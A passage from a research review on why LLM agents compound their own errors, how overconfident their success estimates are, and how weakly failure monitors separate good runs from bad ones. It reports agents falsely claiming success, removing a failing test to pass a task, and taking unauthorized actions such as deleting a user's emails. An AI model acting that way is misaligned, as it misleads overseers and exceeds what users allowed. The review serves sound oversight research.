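Asking models to check their own work had mixed results. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the previous total at every turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks used up their context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the checks. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, also warns that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without outside evidence.

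Shortening the history worked better. When Sinha and colleagues showed a 12-billion-parameter Gemma3 model only its most recent turns, it kept going for longer, and showing it fewer turns helped more. Some of this gain may come from the text being shorter, not from the removal of earlier errors. The method also suits this task unusually well, because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word. On other tasks, an agent that can't see its first 30 steps may not know that it has already run "sync".

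Sinha and colleagues also searched existing annotations of failed agent runs for descriptions of repeated mistakes that ended in failure. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33 per cent on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (household tasks in text). These figures are much weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, since an agent may repeat a mistake simply because the problem is still too hard for it.

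### When the history and the world disagree

If wrong answers in the history cause more errors, developers might remove them. However, *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of why small models repeat a call they have just seen fail, notes that clearing the history also removes the information about what went wrong.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm with two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In AgentCE-Bench, agents use tools to fill in a grid such as a weekly meal plan. The researchers froze 319 runs two-thirds of the way through, after an agent had entered a wrong value and left it uncorrected. They edited the history in different ways and let each model continue from there. They then measured recovery, the share of the next few entries (which could include the wrong one) that were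 right at the end.

A note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised recovery to 66 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for an uninformative note of the same length. Rewriting the history to show that the agent had entered the correct value resulted in 44 per cent recovery, compared with 50 per cent for the unedited history. The model saw the correct value in both cases, but the rewritten history showed the work as already done. The comparison is imperfect because the note came from the user, while the false record appeared as the agent's own action.

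In a second experiment, an agent wrote to the database of a simulated set of everyday apps. Pakhomov and colleagues independently varied whether the tool returned a success message and whether the database really contained the change. The table shows how often the model that took over completed the whole task.

| Message in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present |
|---|---|---|
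| Failure | 45% | 38% |
| Success | 28% | 49% |

A false report of success did more damage than a false report of failure. In repeats with eight models from four companies, six of the models clearly responded to the message differently depending on the state of the database.

Such disagreements also arise without any editing. The agents that produced the AgentCE-Bench histories declared 1,074 runs finished. In 393 of these (37 per cent), the grid contained a wrong value that the tool had confirmed as entered. The confirmation meant only that the tool had stored the value, so anyone reading just the history would see an ordinary successful step.

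Training can make agents recover more often from some kinds of mistakes. *DeLoop* (2026) looks for loops, in which an agent repeats an action and gets the same observation as before. It trains the model to prefer a later action that broke the loop over the repeated one. Looping fell from 57.3 to 6.1 per cent with Qwen3-8B. Like DAgger, this method trains the model on states that the model itself reaches, but it needs no expert because a program can recognize a loop. A false belief about "sync" may never produce a loop, in which case the program would not detect it. *ReflectPO* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to teach recovery more generally, reports only that trained agents can find and correct their errors to some extent.

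### Evidence from longer tasks

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gradually lengthened tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and collected more than 3,100 agent runs. The agents used GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, which are no longer the strongest. As tasks got longer, success rates tended to hold steady or fall slowly at first, then collapsed. The collapse came at much shorter lengths for website tasks than for database tasks. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, success would decline more smoothly. But the longer tasks may also contain harder steps, so the collapse doesn't prove that earlier errors caused later ones.

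One study sorts failed agent runs into seven categories, including "history error accumulation". In one example, an agent builds an intermediate table without excluding deleted records, and every later analysis uses that table. In another, a command fails silently and the agent continues as if it had worked. A language model did the sorting, and on 40 of the runs its labels agreed well with a human annotator's.

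These labels apply to whole runs, so they can't show how much the error rate rises after the first mistake. Wang and colleagues also emphasize planning errors and forgotten instructions more than accumulated errors. The running-total experiment remains the clearest evidence that errors in a history cause new ones, although its task is much simpler than an agent's usual work.

### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated run

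Multiplying an agent's calibrated probabilities of success for each step can give the wrong probability that the whole run succeeds. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss in their survey of uncertainty in agents. Suppose an agent takes two steps, and both succeed if a single coin toss lands heads and fail if it lands tails. A confidence of 50 per cent in each step is calibrated. The product is 25 per cent, but the run succeeds 50 per cent of the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the confidences are still calibrated and the product is still 25 per cent, but the run never succeeds.

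For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, and a correlation of ρ between their successes, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If both rates are 90 per cent and the correlation is 0.5, this gives 85.5 per cent, while the product is 81 per cent.

For longer runs, let pₖ be the success rate of step k over all runs, and qₖ its success rate in runs with no earlier mistake. The chance of a run without mistakes is exactly the product of the q's. Lin and colleagues prove that multiplying the p's instead gives an error no larger than the sum of the gaps |qₖ − pₖ| from step 2 onwards. Each gap is

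qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) √((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁),

where Rₖ₋₁ is the share of runs with no mistake before step k, and ρₖ is the correlation between having no earlier mistake and succeeding at step k. Suppose pₖ is 95 per cent and ρₖ is 0.1. If 90 per cent of runs are still free of mistakes, the gap is 0.7 percentage points. If only 30 per cent are, it is 3.3 points. The same weak correlation therefore matters more later in a run. In a typical 20-step case, the bound exceeds 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13, and it then says nothing, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

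When successes tend to occur together, multiplying the steps' overall success rates underestimates a run's reliability, because a given number of mistakes spoils fewer runs when they are concentrated. For example, if 100 runs of 20 steps contain 20 mistakes scattered at random, about 82 runs will have none. If all 20 mistakes occur in one run, the other 99 will have none. Self-conditioning still makes agents worse because it adds mistakes.

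On ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues found that both models they tested were more likely to succeed at a step if they had made no earlier mistakes. Beyond the first few steps, the product was always too low. In chains of ordinary questions, they found a positive correlation in only one of four conditions, and only just.

So positive correlation alone can't explain it when a product of confidences greatly overstates an agent's reliability. The step confidences themselves may be too high. If an agent's stated confidence is 99 per cent per step but its true success rate is 97 per cent, the product over 20 independent steps is 82 per cent, while the true chance that all 20 succeed is 54 per cent.

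The argument also assumes that a failed step ruins the run, which isn't true of an agent that can retry. Lin and colleagues consider counting a step as successful whenever the task can still succeed afterwards. This definition allows for repairs, but the agent can't observe at the time whether the task can still succeed, and estimating that is the same problem as predicting whether the run will succeed.

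A trigger that checks each step against a fixed threshold guarantees little about the whole run. If each of 100 steps has a 1 per cent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent when the steps fail independently, 1 per cent when they always fail together, and 100 per cent when exactly one fails in every run.

### Do the resulting states look unfamiliar?

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can catch self-induced shift only if the states that follow a mistake look unusual. They do for the driving program, because grass doesn't look like road. But a language-model agent's history can contain a wrong assumption and still be fluent, ordinary text. For example, the note that the customer table is intact also appears in runs where it is true.

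Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether novelty scores rise after an agent's first error, though one may exist under another name. The closest work is *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Its method, OAT, learns from 100 successful runs how a model's activations usually change from step to step. It then scores each step of a failed run by the squared distance between the actual and predicted activations.

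OAT identified the steps that contributed to failure better than prompted frontier models, including GPT-5. The reported gain in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 20 per cent on runs from the same benchmark and 7 per cent on runs from other sources. This is some evidence that harmful steps look unusual. But the prompted models were a weak baseline, since earlier work had found that even leading reasoning models located the faulty step less than 15 per cent of the time.

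The result also doesn't show whether the score rises after the first error and stays high. Yeh and colleagues tested whether OAT could pick out the responsible steps in runs that had already failed. The method records each step's position as a fraction of the run's total length, so in this form it needs a finished run. Its predictions also depend on the activations it has observed, so if an agent builds consistently on a false assumption, the predictions might adjust to it and the later steps would look normal.

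Simpler novelty scores have done poorly. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) first averaged the embeddings (numerical summaries of text) of all the steps in a run and looked for outliers. F1 stayed below 0.70 because the average diluted the bad steps. Comparing the run with its assigned task raised F1 to about 0.82, which suggests that a bad run can resemble a good run of some other task.

Asking a language model to check the history for mistakes may not help much either. *TrajAD* (2026) found that models without special training tended to classify an agent's actions as valid. Phi-3 caught only 28 per cent of the faulty runs, and none of the models could reliably locate the error. These were small models, so stronger ones may do better.

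The frozen runs that Pakhomov and colleagues used would make a direct test fairly easy. Researchers could restore the same run twice, once with the correct value and once with the wrong one, let the agent continue, and compare a novelty score at every later step. They would also need to separate the cases in which a tool reported an error. If the score rises only in those cases, checking for error messages would work just as well.

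## Can an agent tell that its current run is going wrong?

An agent can tell only weakly, and usually late, that its current run is going wrong. Agents state far more confidence in their work than their results justify, and monitors that look accurate across many tasks mostly detect which tasks are hard. When researchers compare successful and failed attempts at the same task, early warnings predict failure at close to chance. A developer can still use these monitors to send hard tasks to a mentor, but not to catch an agent that goes wrong on a task it usually gets right.

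### Stated confidence before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three then-frontier models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that usually require changes to several files. One copy of each model did the work, and another copy estimated the chance of success. The second copy could read the project but couldn't run code. It gave one estimate before the work started, others during the run, and one after seeing the finished patch (the proposed code change). In a separate condition, the researchers prompted it to look for bugs in the patch before estimating.

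| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every estimate was much too high. Overconfidence on failed tasks was also more common than underconfidence on successful ones. On failed tasks, 62 per cent of the estimates gave a 70 per cent or higher chance of success, while on successful tasks only 11 per cent gave a chance below 30 per cent.

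A developer could correct inflated numbers by scaling them down if successful runs still scored higher than failed ones, but they barely did. The table gives AUROCs for telling success from failure, with 95 per cent intervals where Kaddour and colleagues report them.

| Model | Before | After | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
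| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

With only 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, the intervals are too wide to rank the methods. Still, all three models predicted success slightly better before the work than after it, although they had less information. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the model gave a 45 per cent chance of success because it might not know the exact name of an internal option. After seeing a plausible patch, it gave 82 per cent, but the patch failed. The model had identified epistemic uncertainty about the name at the start, and its confidence rose although nobody had looked the name up.

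Confidence fell during the runs, but later estimates were generally no better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at three quarters, which was below its success rate. Estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within 5 percentage points of each other throughout, and Claude's fell slightly more in the successful runs. A rule that interrupted Claude when its confidence fell below 50 per cent would therefore have done so late in most runs, whether or not they were going well. Only Gemini's AUROC improved during the work, from 0.49 to 0.64.

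### What a search for bugs adds

Asking the model to look for bugs lowered its estimates, but this improves the ranking only if estimates fall more for bad patches than for good ones. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones, so a simple correction could have done almost as well. They fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures for Gemini, and by 8 and 16 for Claude. The gains in ranking for Gemini and Claude are promising, but neither was statistically significant. One failed patch, for a library catalogue, received an estimate of 85 per cent in a standard review and 25 per cent in a search for bugs, which found that a later function would leave out the new field.

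Checking whether the three models agreed didn't help much either. Before the work, they agreed on whether they would succeed on 87 per cent of tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. After a search for bugs, they agreed on 44 per cent of tasks, and 38 per cent of those predictions were right. Models from different developers can evidently overestimate their chances on the same tasks, just as they often give the same wrong answers.

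### Newer models

Later models are still overconfident. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 estimated their own scores on ProgramBench, a set of programming tasks graded by hidden tests. Both overestimated by about 20 points on average, and their estimates had little relation to their actual scores on each task. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs that scored below 50. On a task involving PHP's source code, Sol and Claude Opus 5 both recognized that the work had gone badly, yet both estimated scores of around 70 when the actual scores were 7 and 14.5.

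*Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success before they started tasks in a terminal. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, compared with 38 to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Stronger models may therefore be better calibrated, though this comparison is only weak evidence about how well their estimates rank tasks by chance of success. On the harder of the two benchmarks, every model lowered its estimate, but by less than its success rate fell.

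In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents' probability estimates were poor at ranking which of their forecasting models would succeed. The agents built the models from simulated financial data, concluded whether the returns were predictable, and estimated the probability that their model would beat a simple average over the next 360 months. When three commercial agents labelled Opus, Sol and Terra concluded that returns were predictable, they gave average probabilities of 59, 69 and 66 per cent, but their models beat the simple average 41, 48 and 35 per cent of the time. Knowing an agent's probability as well as its yes-or-no conclusion barely helped predict whether its model would beat the simple average.

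The feedback agents receive may be one reason for this overconfidence. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that used code to run a business system and almost always reported success, whatever the outcome. The agent got an error message when it misspelled a field name, but not when it made a bad business decision. In one run, it made up a rule to store damaged LED boards in the fridge, and its code ran without errors. The bicycle shop's "sync" command also gives no warning.

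### Hard tasks and bad runs

Besides studying stated confidence, researchers have trained monitors on agents' commands, messages and activations, and have reported AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows why such a number can be misleading.

Their example uses two tasks from Django, a web framework, which one agent attempted ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that uses no information from the run it is scoring could give every attempt at the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second 0.9.

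There were ten failures and ten successes, so the AUROC compares 100 pairs:

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second task | First task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| First task | First task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Second task | Second task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| First task | Second task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

The total is 90 out of 100, which gives a pooled AUROC of 0.90. The pooled AUROC compares runs from all tasks, while the within-task AUROC uses only the 18 pairs in which both runs attempted the same task. All 18 pairs are ties, so the within-task AUROC is 0.50. The predictor's scores indicate which task is harder but not which attempts at a given task will fail.

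In larger collections, pairs from the same task almost disappear. If w is their share of all pairs, then

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC across tasks.

In the data sets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, w was at most 0.00068. Raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect), with everything else unchanged, would add only 0.0003 to the pooled figure. A researcher who looked only at pooled results could easily miss the difference between a useless run monitor and a perfect one.

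The same problem affects stated confidence. Kaddour and colleagues ran each model once per task, so their AUROCs can't show whether a model's stated confidence reflects the difficulty of the task or the quality of the attempt. If the estimates mostly reflect difficulty, that would help explain why reading the finished patch didn't improve them.

### How early monitors do within a task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested monitors on collections of runs in which the same model attempted the same tasks repeatedly. The first collection in the table contains 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models, and the second contains 67,074 by the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder. Automata and EarlyEval are other researchers' monitors.

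| Predictor | Models | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the task, without looking at the run | Llama 3 | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Automata, after one turn | Llama 3 | 0.565 | 0.507 |
| Behaviour in the first 5 turns | Llama 3 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Behaviour in the first 20 turns | Llama 3 | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| EarlyEval, before the first step | Qwen3-Coder | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |
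| EarlyEval, at the end of the run | Qwen3-Coder | up to 0.77 | below 0.58 |

Across the methods they tried, early monitors scored roughly 0.50 to 0.55 within a task.

A model's activations might show that a run is going wrong even when its visible behaviour does not. To test this, researchers trained linear probes on two open models that had each attempted 500 software tasks ten times. The probes read the activations at four layers after one, three, five and ten turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other, where chance is 0.5. The probes could recover the length of the text and the identity of the project almost perfectly from the same activations, so they were able to read information from them. For the first model, the data ruled out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55, but not a weaker signal. A more complex probe might also find a signal that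 a linear one misses.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, found the same in 147,002 coding runs. They fine-tuned a small language model to predict failure from the first 20,000 tokens of a run. Its within-task AUROC was 0.50 (interval 0.48 to 0.51), no better than chance. The runs were well under way by then. In the largest group, 87.5 per cent had run tests and 32.8 per cent had edited code.

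Some of the better results rely on information that would not be available during a live run. Checking a run when it is 25 per cent complete requires knowing its final length, and failed runs often have unusual lengths. Automata scored 0.63 within a task at such a checkpoint, but only 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that showed it about as much of the run. The final length alone scored 0.61. Kaddour and colleagues also used fractions of the finished run for their mid-run estimates, so even Gemini's late improvement may not carry over to a live agent.

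### Hard issue, weak model or bad run

A monitor tested on several models can also detect which model is running. Shi and Assunção (2026) separated the model's identity from the difficulty of the issue (a reported software problem) in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* They used 3,492 runs by seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with each model attempting each issue once. They scored each issue's difficulty by how many of 16 other models failed it.

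That score had a pooled AUROC of 0.92, while monitors that read the first 20 steps had about 0.62. In comparisons of different models on the same issue, each model's overall failure rate had an AUROC of 0.72, and the monitors had about 0.60. When a stronger model failed an issue that a weaker one solved, the monitors did worse than chance, at 0.42. They had apparently learned to recognize weaker models by how those models write and work. Adding a monitor's score to a predictor that used difficulty and model identity changed the AUROC by less than 0.02 in every version, which Shi and Assunção treat as equivalent to no change.

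The monitors couldn't distinguish good runs from bad ones, even though attempts at the same issue can end differently. In a smaller test with two Llama models that attempted each issue at least four times, 42 per cent of the variation in outcomes came from differences between runs on the same issue.

Monitors may perform poorly early in a run partly because the agent hasn't yet made its decisive mistake. If that mistake comes at turn 30, even a perfect monitor can't detect it at turn 5. A within-task AUROC near 0.5 early in a run can therefore mean that the outcome is still open rather than that the monitor is bad. This suggests that better monitors alone may not provide early warnings.

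These three studies of coding agents aren't fully independent, because Assunção is an author of all of them and two use the same 67,074 Qwen3-Coder runs. A separate study, *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. It replayed runs in which an agent had to locate the files relevant to a bug, and found that uncertainty about the outcome depended mainly on the task, not on individual steps.

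### How good a monitor would have to be

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also estimated when stopping runs early would let an agent solve more tasks. They replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counted the tasks solved. Stopping a run that would fail frees tokens for other tasks, but stopping one that would succeed wastes the tokens it has already used. With simulated monitors of different quality, early stopping helped only when the within-task AUROC after five turns reached 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. With Qwen3-Coder's runs, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets from 2 to 10 million tokens.

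Those thresholds concern computation, not safety. An operator who wants to avoid losing a customer database would accept many more false alarms than one who wants to save tokens. But a weak ranking makes any trigger expensive. Suppose that the scores of failed and successful runs follow normal distributions with the same variance, and that the operator sets the threshold so that 5 per cent of successful runs set it off:

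| Within-task AUROC | Share of failed runs caught |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 7% |
| 0.65 | 14% |
| 0.84 | 41% |
| 0.93 | 67% |

At 0.55, the monitor catches hardly more failures than random interruptions would. Lowering the threshold catches more failures, but it also interrupts nearly as large a share of the good runs.

In a collection with 17 models, monitors tended to do worse within a task on more capable models (a rank correlation of −0.66). The AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Among the Llama 3 models, the AUROC after ten turns fell from 0.64 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 0.57 for the 405-billion-parameter one. The 17-model comparison rests on only about 60 pairs of runs per model, and the models differ in more than capability. But if the pattern holds, results from small open agents will overstate how well monitors work on frontier agents.

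### Counting steps instead

Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step for the probability that the run would succeed. They compared these estimates with one of the simplest baselines, the number of steps so far. They tested agents on HotpotQA, which has questions that require several searches, and ALFWorld, which has household tasks that allowed up to 50 steps. Each AUROC measures how well a score separated steps in successful runs from steps in failed ones.

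| Test | Model | Stated confidence | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.293 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, counting steps was a much better way to detect failing runs than asking the agent how confident it was. Llama's confidence even tended to be higher in runs that failed. Step count works because successful runs finish early, while failing runs continue until they reach the step limit. Step count also partly measures task difficulty. Qwen averaged 16 steps on the easiest type of task and succeeded 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 steps and 13.5 per cent on the hardest.

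Most HotpotQA runs had about three steps, so the step count revealed little. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions, the step count ranked runs no better than chance, and stated confidence ranked them better. Whether an agent's confidence adds anything therefore depends on the task and the model, and a developer has to check it for each use.

Agents became more overconfident late in a run in all four of Lin and colleagues' set-ups. In the first ten steps on ALFWorld, Qwen's stated chance of success was 12 percentage points too low on average. In the last ten of the 50 steps, it was 42 points too high. Most runs still going by then were failing, and the agent didn't lower its estimate enough. An average over the whole run hides the problem because the early and late errors partly cancel.

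Lin and colleagues adjusted Llama's estimates to match observed frequencies, which reduced the calibration error from 0.65 to almost zero. The adjusted estimates still ranked runs no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.498, because the correction had turned nearly every estimate into the average success rate.

On τ²-bench, Oh and colleagues found AUROCs no higher than 0.69. Average uncertainty during a run didn't clearly separate failures from successes, and on telecom tasks it fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than successful ones. These AUROCs are pooled across tasks, so some of the small signal may come from task difficulty. For comparison, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested different agents on the same benchmark and found that the failure rate in other attempts at the same task had a median pooled AUROC of 0.855.

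### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Prompting may simply fail to bring out what an agent could learn to report. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent to state its confidence at every step, with a reward for accuracy of

1 − (c − Y)²,

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the run eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent earns the most on average by stating the true probability. If a run has a 30 per cent chance of success, a stated confidence of 0.9 earns 0.43 on average, while 0.3 earns 0.79.

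On recorded runs, training raised the pooled AUROC of the agent's confidence from 0.52 to 0.68 on ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 on text adventures and from 0.46 to 0.85 on a simulated shop. But a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained confidence on the first two. When Hathidara removed the influence of step number and output length, the trained confidence still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, so the agent had learned something beyond those two factors.

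In live runs, the trained agent could identify from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. Telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task was still harder, although there was some early signal in the text adventures. Training also made entropy a less reliable signal. The agent's token probabilities became much more concentrated, and on two of the three tests low entropy was then associated with failure more often than with success. A developer who trains an agent this way would have to stop relying on entropy, or at least retest it.

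### Is the warning early enough for irreversible actions?

Difficulty is the more promising basis for deference, because a developer can sometimes estimate it before the agent starts. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a model by Ge and colleagues that predicted success on new coding tasks with an AUROC of 0.84, or 0.79 from the problem description alone. Simpler predictors based on the description and the project scored only about 0.60 on their own collections. He and colleagues' pre-run estimate scored 0.48 on projects it hadn't seen, even though outcomes in their data depended mainly on the task. So developers can often predict difficulty, but they can't count on doing so in an unfamiliar project.

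In the Django example, deferring on the second task would prevent nine of the ten failures and interrupt one run that would have succeeded. That is a very good result if all failures are equally harmful. But it would not prevent the one failure on the easy task, and it would probably also miss a routine `make migrate` that deletes three tables, because that task would count as easy too.

To catch that kind of failure, the signal has to come from the run itself, before the harmful command. Lin and colleagues measured when agents first make a mistake on ALFWorld, using a planner that knows how far each state is from the goal. In runs with at least one mistake, the first came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Average confidence in the mistaken action was 86 per cent for Qwen and 84 per cent for Llama. The agents could undo these mistakes,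 and in about 60 per cent of these runs they later got back to where they had been before the mistake. Even so, only 10 per cent of Qwen's runs and 8 per cent of Llama's eventually succeeded, because undoing the damage used up too many steps.

With the Llama 3 agents, monitors scored 0.54 within a task after five turns and 0.65 after twenty. A weak signal that improves this way can help limit damage that builds up over many steps, but it is much less useful when a single command does all the damage. Suppose the shop's agent runs "sync" on its sixth turn. A warning at turn twenty might help someone stop the agent before it sends a faulty delivery list to the courier, but the phone numbers would already be gone.

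The monitors are also trained on labels that may miss the harm. The coding studies count a run as successful if the final patch passes the tests, so a run in which the agent deletes a column that no test checks could be labeled a success in the training data. To test whether monitors can predict irreversible actions, researchers would need to label what individual commands did and check whether a score rises just before the destructive ones. None of these studies did that, so near-chance prediction of failed runs doesn't prove that destructive commands are equally hard to predict.

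## Do agents' serious errors happen in unfamiliar situations?

Many of agents' serious errors seem to happen during ordinary work, where a detector of unfamiliar inputs would be unlikely to flag them. Nobody has measured how many. A break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a partial exception, because those agents came across something strange. For many errors, doubt about what the user wants or permits may be a better trigger for deferring than novelty, but only if that doubt makes the agent stop.

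### The argument in numbers

The worry is that a novelty trigger would miss most of an agent's mistakes. Models trained on much of the web get few inputs that a detector would flag as new, but agents built on them still make mistakes. By this argument, most of those mistakes must happen on inputs that look familiar.

Whether "most" is right depends on the error rates. Suppose an agent gets 1,000 requests, with these invented numbers:

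| | Requests | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| Familiar | 980 | 5% | 49 |

A perfect novelty detector makes the agent defer on all 20 novel requests and on nothing else. It catches 6 of the 55 errors, or 11 per cent. That is still a good use of 20 interruptions, since deferring on 20 random requests would catch about one error. But the detector's AUROC is 1 for novelty and only 0.55 for errors, because the other 49 errors get the same score as nearly all the successes.

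Half of the errors would fall on novel requests if the error rate on familiar ones dropped to about 0.6 per cent, or if about 14 per cent of requests were novel. The detector therefore becomes more useful if agents improve faster on familiar requests than on novel ones. If an average error on a novel request did ten times as much harm as one on a familiar request, the six errors on novel requests would account for 55 per cent of the harm, so a detector that caught only those six would still prevent most of it.

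So the argument depends on three quantities: the share of requests that are detectably novel, the error rates on those requests and on the rest, and the harm the errors cause. Nobody seems to have published these for a deployed agent. The share of requests that count as novel also depends on what data they are compared with, and it is smallest when they are compared with the pretraining data.

### Errors in ordinary work

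The claim that agents fail on familiar-looking work has better support. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a fictional company's sales orders, purchases and holiday requests. The agents handled these by writing code for a standard business program. Claude scored above 80 per cent on the easy tasks. Scores fell as tasks combined more decisions and constraints, even though each constraint was mundane.

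In one task, company policy was to buy only from American vendors. The program had a field for each vendor's country, but the agent's code picked vendors with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names. In another, the agent ignored a rule that days off should be consecutive. The agent that had made up a rule about storing damaged LED boards in a fridge then searched the database for a fridge, found nothing and assumed someone had already thrown the boards away.

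The study didn't measure how far the tasks were from any reference distribution. The combination of five ordinary constraints may well be new, but most harmless requests are also new combinations of ordinary parts.

Agents also overstep their authority in everyday tasks. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes the list but also archives several threads and deletes a handful of messages. The deleted messages are only promotions, so a test for harm would not flag the agent's actions.

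Zhang and colleagues collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions and turned them into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and shopping. They ran each task once with each of 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and agent software. Agents could complete every task without overstepping, and they could ask a simulated user questions. They still took an unauthorized action in 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for one combination with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 per cent for one with GLM 5.3.

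Agents overstepped in 23.5 per cent of runs under the ordinary pressures of a task and in 17.6 per cent when someone had planted malicious content. A planted instruction is arguably the less familiar input, so unfamiliarity doesn't seem to drive these errors, though developers also train models to resist such instructions. In matched tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9 per cent of runs when the action would do direct harm and in 20.8 per cent when it would not, so the prospect of harm made them only slightly more careful, if at all.

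Inability isn't the main reason for these errors either. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents 648 test cases that offer both a permitted route and an unauthorized shortcut, and reports at least one clean success on 86 per cent of the tasks.

### Which signals could register which errors?

Agents make errors for several reasons, and a signal that detects errors from one cause may miss those from another. The table sorts errors by cause, with examples from the bicycle shop. The last three columns are inferences from how each signal works, because nobody seems to have tested the signals on each cause separately.

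| Cause | Example | Distance from familiar inputs | Disagreement between models | Signals inside one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The agent doesn't know that "sync" deletes columns | Only if the tool is itself unfamiliar | Yes, unless the models share the mistake | Often, if the model is unsure |
| Misread instruction | Told to email customers who ordered in May, it emails everyone | Rarely | If the models read the request differently | If several readings compete |
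| Wrong view of what is authorized | Asked which old orders could go, it deletes them | Rarely | If some models would only list them | If the model has doubts about permission |
| Pursuit of a measurable stand-in for the goal | Asked to fix the checkout page, it removes the test that was failing | Rarely at first | Little, if training gave the models the same habit | Perhaps in the activations or written reasoning |
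| Random slip | It types the wrong year in a date filter | Rarely | Yes | Often, in the token probabilities |

Distance performs worst because, although it can detect missing knowledge when the subject is new, the other four kinds of error can all occur in requests that resemble many others.

Errors from pursuing a stand-in for the real goal are the hardest to catch with uncertainty estimates, because the agent may have no doubts to detect. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* attributes its agents' false reports of success to training on code, which gives an agent constant feedback about whether its programs run. The agent may therefore learn to treat a program that runs as a task done well. The study doesn't test this explanation. If it is right, an agent would be as confident after a bad purchase as after a good one.

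Real errors don't always fit one row. The agent that searched vendors' names for "American" understood the policy and presumably could have used the country field. The error might have been a slip, or a habit of writing whatever code runs. One way to find out is to repeat the task and see whether the error comes back.

### Why only variable errors show up as disagreement

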